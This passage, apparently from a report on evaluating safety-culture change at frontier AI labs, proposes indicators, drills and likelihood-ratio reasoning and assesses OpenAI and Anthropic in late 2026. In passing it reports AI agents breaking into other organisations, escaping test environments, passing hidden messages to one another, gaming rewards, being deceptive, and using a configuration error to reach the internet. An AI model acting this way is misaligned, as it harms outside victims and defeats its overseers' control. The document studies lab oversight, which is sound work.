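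Consultants who hope for another contract have a reason to find progress, especially when they are measuring the effects of their own programme, as NASA's consultants did after the Columbia accident. Survey developers also have an interest in the result. A guide from EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US government nuclear sites, says that the benefit of publishing one 2023 study was "to validate an accepted belief". The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and may well be sound, but research deserves less weight when it sets out to confirm a belief rather than test it. A lab could reduce the problem by having its board hire the assessor, fixing the fee in advance and giving the reform work to someone else.

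A lab that first surveys its staff after a disaster has no earlier answers to compare with. Since accidents lower scores, almost any later survey may look like progress. The lab can't fix this by asking people what they thought a year earlier, because they now know what happened. But old alerts, waivers and changes to test dates still carry their original times and signatures, so an outsider can count them the same way for the year before the accident and the year after.

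The table shows which of Schein's three levels of culture each instrument reaches.

| Instrument | Level of culture it reaches | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Stated values, and what staff think the practices are | The average hides small teams, and recent accidents move the score |
| Interviews and group discussions | Stated values, and some assumptions if the questions concern real cases | Frightened people give safe answers, and a few vivid stories may not be typical |
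| Review of internal policies | Stated values | The policy may describe work that nobody does |
| Sampling of logs, waivers and decisions | Practices | Nobody can sample a record that staff never made |
| Watching people work | Practices | People behave better while someone is watching |
| Rating of published safety frameworks | Stated values | Good writing earns credit without good conduct |
| Audit with access to staff and records | Practices and stated values, with clues to assumptions where the two conflict | The auditor may depend on the company for access and fees |

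## A test of culture change at a frontier lab

Behaviour is good evidence that a lab's safety culture has changed if it requires the lab to give up something valuable and would be unlikely without the change. New rules and promises to put safety first are weak evidence, because almost any lab will announce them after a serious failure, even if its habits haven't changed.

An expensive safety measure does not by itself show that a lab's culture has changed. OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, but a lab that only wanted to avoid another public embarrassment might spend that much too. Delaying a launch is also expensive, but OpenAI had already done so in July 2025, when it postponed the release of a downloadable model about a week before the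 planned date to do more safety testing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). A delay in 2026 is therefore evidence of change only if the old OpenAI would probably have gone ahead in the same position.

### What to count

Someone outside the lab should choose the indicators and work out the baselines before seeing any results. For most indicators, the baseline is the year before the failure.

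| Indicator | Data source | Baseline | Expected direction | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed at safety staff's request | Safety recommendations and the release calendar | Share of requests granted in the year before | Up | Announce a date too early, then "delay" to the real one |
| Stop decisions overruled, with reasons | Signed statements by whoever overruled them | Waivers and exceptions in the year before | Down, with a written reason every time | Talk staff out of stopping, so there is nothing to overrule |
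| Time from first warning to executive action | Alert logs and messages | At OpenAI, about eight weeks from the first sighting of the message board to the halt on 19 July | Down | Start the clock at the formal report |
| Near-miss reports | Incident register | Reports per 1,000 agent runs in the year before | Up, then down | File trivial reports, or discourage awkward ones |
| Safety actions closed on time | The register, with an outsider inspecting a sample | Share closed on time in the year before | Up | Close the easy items, or set distant deadlines |
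| What happens to people who dissent | Pay, promotion and exit records | Colleagues of the same grade who did not dissent | No difference after two years | Keep dissenters in post but take away their work |
| Turnover of safety staff | Personnel records and exit interviews | Turnover among research staff | Close to the research staff's rate | Change people's titles so that their exits do not count |
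| Disclosure delay | Security records and messages to victims | At OpenAI, at least 29 days for the Australian breach | Down to a few days | Put off recording a breach as confirmed |
| Serious incidents the lab finds before outsiders do | Incident register and outsiders' reports | Share in the year before | Up | Classify outsiders' discoveries as minor |
| Test warnings that reach an executive | Unannounced drills | The first few drills | Up | Tip people off |

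The assessor needs to count refused requests as well as granted ones. A lab that delayed two releases when its safety staff had asked for two delays is very different from one whose staff had asked for twenty.

The length of a disclosure delay depends on whether it is measured from the incident or from the lab's discovery of it. Tom's Hardware counted ten days between the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's admission to the company, but OpenAI made contact on the day it recognised what its agents had done. An assessor should record both the time from incident to recognition, which better monitoring shortens, and the time from recognition to disclosure, which a willingness to pass on bad news shortens. Sometimes neither interval is public. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Google, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, confirmed on 18 September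 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Outsiders don't know when Google found out, so they can't tell whether it detected the hacks late or delayed disclosing them.

Several of these numbers will be small. If a safety team of 40 normally loses 15% of its members a year, six departures would be typical, but ten or more would happen by chance about one year in fifteen. The exit interviews would probably be more informative than the number of departures.

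### Why reports should rise before they fall

A successful reform should at first produce more reports of near misses, because staff look harder for them and have less reason to keep quiet, as in Edmondson's better-led hospital units. The figures below are invented.

| | Near misses that happen | Share that staff report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the reform | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| First year after | 60 | 50% | 30 |
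| Third year after | 30 | 60% | 18 |

In the first year, near misses fall by a quarter while reports nearly quadruple. A board that judged the reform by the number of reports would probably abandon it just as it was starting to work.

Reports could also rise because the lab is becoming more dangerous. Security engineers can help to distinguish the two causes by hiding harmless warning signs in the logs and counting how many of them staff report. If staff report 15 out of 30, they are probably catching about half of the real ones too, so 30 reports of real near misses would suggest that about 60 occurred. This estimate is rough, since a real near miss may be much harder to spot than a planted sign.

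The assessor should also date each incident by when it happened, since a lab that searches its old records will find old problems. Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 test transcripts to about 481 million and reported a fourth break-in, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. That break-in belongs in the baseline, although Anthropic disclosed it after its reforms had begun. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which EconoTimes reported in November, concerns at least 80 escapes from test environments, and the assessor needs to date each one before counting it for or against a change.

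Even a huge search may miss things, because the labs use AI models to read most of these transcripts. Gioino reported that Alan Chan of GovAI called the AI tools investigators had used on agents' records "super, super unreliable".

### What six quiet months are worth

Suppose that serious incidents, such as break-ins at other organisations, happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of having none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). For six months:

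- at one incident a year, the chance is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61
- at half that rate, it is e^(−0.25), or about 0.78

So a lab that has not changed has a 61% chance of going six months without an incident, and a lab that has halved its incident rate has a 78% chance. Six months without an incident is therefore about 1.3 times as likely if the lab has halved its rate (a likelihood ratio of 0.78/0.61).

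Updating a belief means multiplying the odds by this ratio. Someone who starts with a 30% belief that the lab has changed has odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Six quiet months raise the odds to only 0.55, a probability of about 35%.

Suppose the lab cancels a major launch a month beforehand because its safety staff object. If a changed lab would do this half the time and an unchanged lab one time in ten, the likelihood ratio is 5, and the 30% probability that the lab has changed rises to 68%. It would take more than three quiet years to raise it that much.

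| Evidence | Chance if the lab has changed | Chance if it has not | Likelihood ratio | A 30% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six quiet months | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.3 | 35% |
| One serious incident in six months | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 22% |
| Launch cancelled with little outside attention | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 68% |
| Launch cancelled under heavy scrutiny | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 46% |
| Six quiet months, and a launch cancelled with little attention | 0.39 | 0.06 | 6.4 | 73% |

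The estimates of how likely a lab is to cancel launches are guesses, and the guess for an unchanged lab matters most. When journalists and governments are watching, even an unchanged lab has good reasons to cancel, so a cancellation is much weaker evidence of culture change. If no model has given the lab's safety staff cause to object, the absence of cancelled launches is not evidence either way.

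The calculation for quiet months makes three doubtful assumptions: that incidents are independent, that "change" means half as many of them, and that nothing else changes in the meantime. Incidents at a lab may come in clusters, as OpenAI's did when agents shared their methods, which would make a quiet spell even weaker evidence of change. Detection also usually improves after a failure. If a reform halves the number of incidents but doubles the share that the lab notices, the number it records stays the same and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.

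More capable models have the opposite effect. If they double the rate at every lab, the probability of six quiet months is 0.37 at an unchanged lab and 0.61 at a changed one, and the ratio rises to about 1.6.

Multiplying the ratios for similar acts also overstates the evidence. An unchanged lab that cancels one launch to protect its reputation would probably cancel another for the same reason, so two cancellations together have a ratio well below 5 times 5.

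### A test warning sent upward

A drill can provide evidence much faster than waiting for accidents would. In this one, security staff outside the research department plant harmless signs that agents in isolated tests are leaving each other messages. A contractor who is in on the drill reports the signs by the normal route. The chair of the board's safety committee knows about the drill, but nobody who will handle the report does.

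The assessor records when someone acknowledges the report, when it reaches a person with stop authority, when it reaches an executive, and what that person does. The lab might aim for the report to reach someone with stop authority within an hour and an executive within a day. The assessor also compares the original report with what the executive hears, because a message can arrive on time without the warning. For example, the executive might learn within an hour only that there is "an issue with a package server". A drill should catch this kind of loss, which kept news of the message board from OpenAI's leaders in July.

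The drill ends before anyone contacts an outside organisation. Nobody should face discipline over the result, or staff will put their effort into spotting drills. Everyone also has to treat each warning as real until the chair says it isn't, because people might otherwise delay acting on a genuine warning while they check whether it is a test.

Suppose such a warning gets through 50% of the time at an unchanged lab and 90% of the time at a changed one. Five successes in a row would have a 3% chance at the first lab and a 59% chance at the second. The likelihood ratio is about 19, enough to raise a 30% belief that the lab has changed to 89%. It would take nearly six quiet years to provide equally strong evidence. However, this belief is only about whether warnings get through. A lab could become very good at passing warnings to an executive who ignores them, so the drills complement the record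 of real decisions but can't replace it.

The five drills should also differ. One might happen on a weekend, another in the week before a launch, and another in a team that recently joined the company.

### When to check

The assessment should combine regular reviews with reviews after major events, like the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. For culture change after a failure, reviews on three dates and after two events seem most useful.

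- Three months: Check that the promised rules, posts and budgets exist, fix the baselines, and run the first drill. It is too early to judge habits.
- One year: Reports should be up and disclosure delays down. Look at every stop decision and every refusal.
- Three years: Reports should be falling while planted signs still get noticed. At a fast-growing lab, most staff will have arrived since the failure, so good results can no longer depend on their having lived through it.
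- The first conflict with a major launch: Find out what safety staff asked for, who decided, and whether preparations for the launch carried on in the meantime.
- The first change of leader: Repeat the drills within six months of a new chief executive, head of research or head of safety taking over. Some reforms last only as long as the person who cares about them.

Three good years would still not prove that the lab's culture had changed. BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster came five years after the explosion at its Texas City refinery, and NASA lost Columbia 17 years after Challenger.

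### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

Only the three-month date has passed, counting from OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July. The public record covers only some of the indicators.

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed | GPT-6.1 Astra, September | None known since July |
| Stop decisions overruled | Not public | Not public |
| First warning to executive action | Not public for events since July | Stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found suspicious transcripts |
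| Near-miss reports | Some incidents published, but no total | Some incidents published, but no total |
| Safety actions closed on time | Not public | Not public |
| People who dissented | Three disputed dismissals | Not public |
| Turnover of safety staff | Several senior departures, but no rate | Not public |
| Disclosure delay | At least 29 days for Australia | Three days for the July discoveries |
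| Who found the incidents | OpenAI, victims and outside researchers | Anthropic found its four break-ins, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Drills of this kind | None known | None known |

Within ten weeks, OpenAI faced its first conflict between safety and a major launch. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was unusually deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considered the theory that OpenAI was trying to excite investors, and noted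 that investors seemed to be reacting badly to safety worries.

This was a sacrifice, but a likelihood ratio near 2 seems fairer than one near 5. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, had delayed a model before, and confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. It had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, so it lost weeks rather than the whole product line.

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after its monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes. That was clearly more cautious than its response to the alert of 27 June, before the failure, when ExploitGym kept running. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold in August, and wrote that this work came "at significant cost". But a lab whose culture had not changed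 might have been nervous enough to do the same two months after a public disaster.

OpenAI has begun to disclose more. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described six incidents on 17 September, the first under a new disclosure framework. Employees can flag incidents for publication, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. But the company's leaders appoint that group, so they keep a good deal of influence over what the public learns.

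The Australian delay is the clearest evidence against a change in culture, because at least 29 days of it came after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders are also still finding incidents. In September, according to Ortutay, OpenAI disclosed unexpected visits to US government websites, and on the same day the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack an Education Department site.

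Other events are hard to count as evidence for or against a change in culture. The July reorganisation of OpenAI's safety staff came before the attack, so it is part of the baseline. The October dismissals would be strong evidence against a change if the three employees' account is right, but almost no evidence if OpenAI's account is right.

Anthropic is harder to assess because much of its caution came before July. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. Anthropic says that during its month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It was also already exposing its work to outside criticism. For instance, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a risk report from February did not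 adequately support its conclusion. A lab that was already fairly careful can behave well after an accident without having changed, so good conduct since July is weaker evidence of change at Anthropic than it would be at a careless lab.

The best evidence of change is Anthropic's retraction of claims it made in July, when it contrasted its break-ins with OpenAI's and attributed its own mainly to operational problems. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It gave up a flattering comparison with its main rival while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

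Anthropic also gave METR broader terms than OpenAI had. The investigation is due to last eight weeks at first, compared with six days on site at OpenAI, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic could probably have kept the incident quiet. But it disclosed the incident 12 weeks after it happened, and it is unclear when Anthropic found out.

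Some evidence points the other way. In February, Anthropic replaced hard commitments in its safety framework with goals that were "nonbinding but publicly-declared", according to a news report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The change came before the failure, but Anthropic has not publicly restored its commitment to pause unilaterally. A lab that had learned to distrust its judgement under pressure might have done so.

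Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. At the end of the month, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its own training and tests after the incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The two positions seem somewhat inconsistent. But a pause that a lab does not advertise is unlikely to be a publicity stunt, so this one may be better evidence of caution than a pause announced in advance.

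Outsiders don't know how many delays either lab's safety staff requested and failed to get, whether anyone overruled a stop, or how the people who objected have fared since. They also don't know how long OpenAI took to act on the alert in September, or how often its responders have followed the 30-minute rule. An auditor with the access that Brundage and colleagues recommend could answer most of these questions. Until one does, an overall grade for either lab would depend mostly on guesses about the blank rows.

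Anthropic has not yet had a known conflict with a major launch since July. OpenAI has had one, but its one-year check falls in July 2027, when it may be preparing to go public or have shareholders expecting quarterly results.
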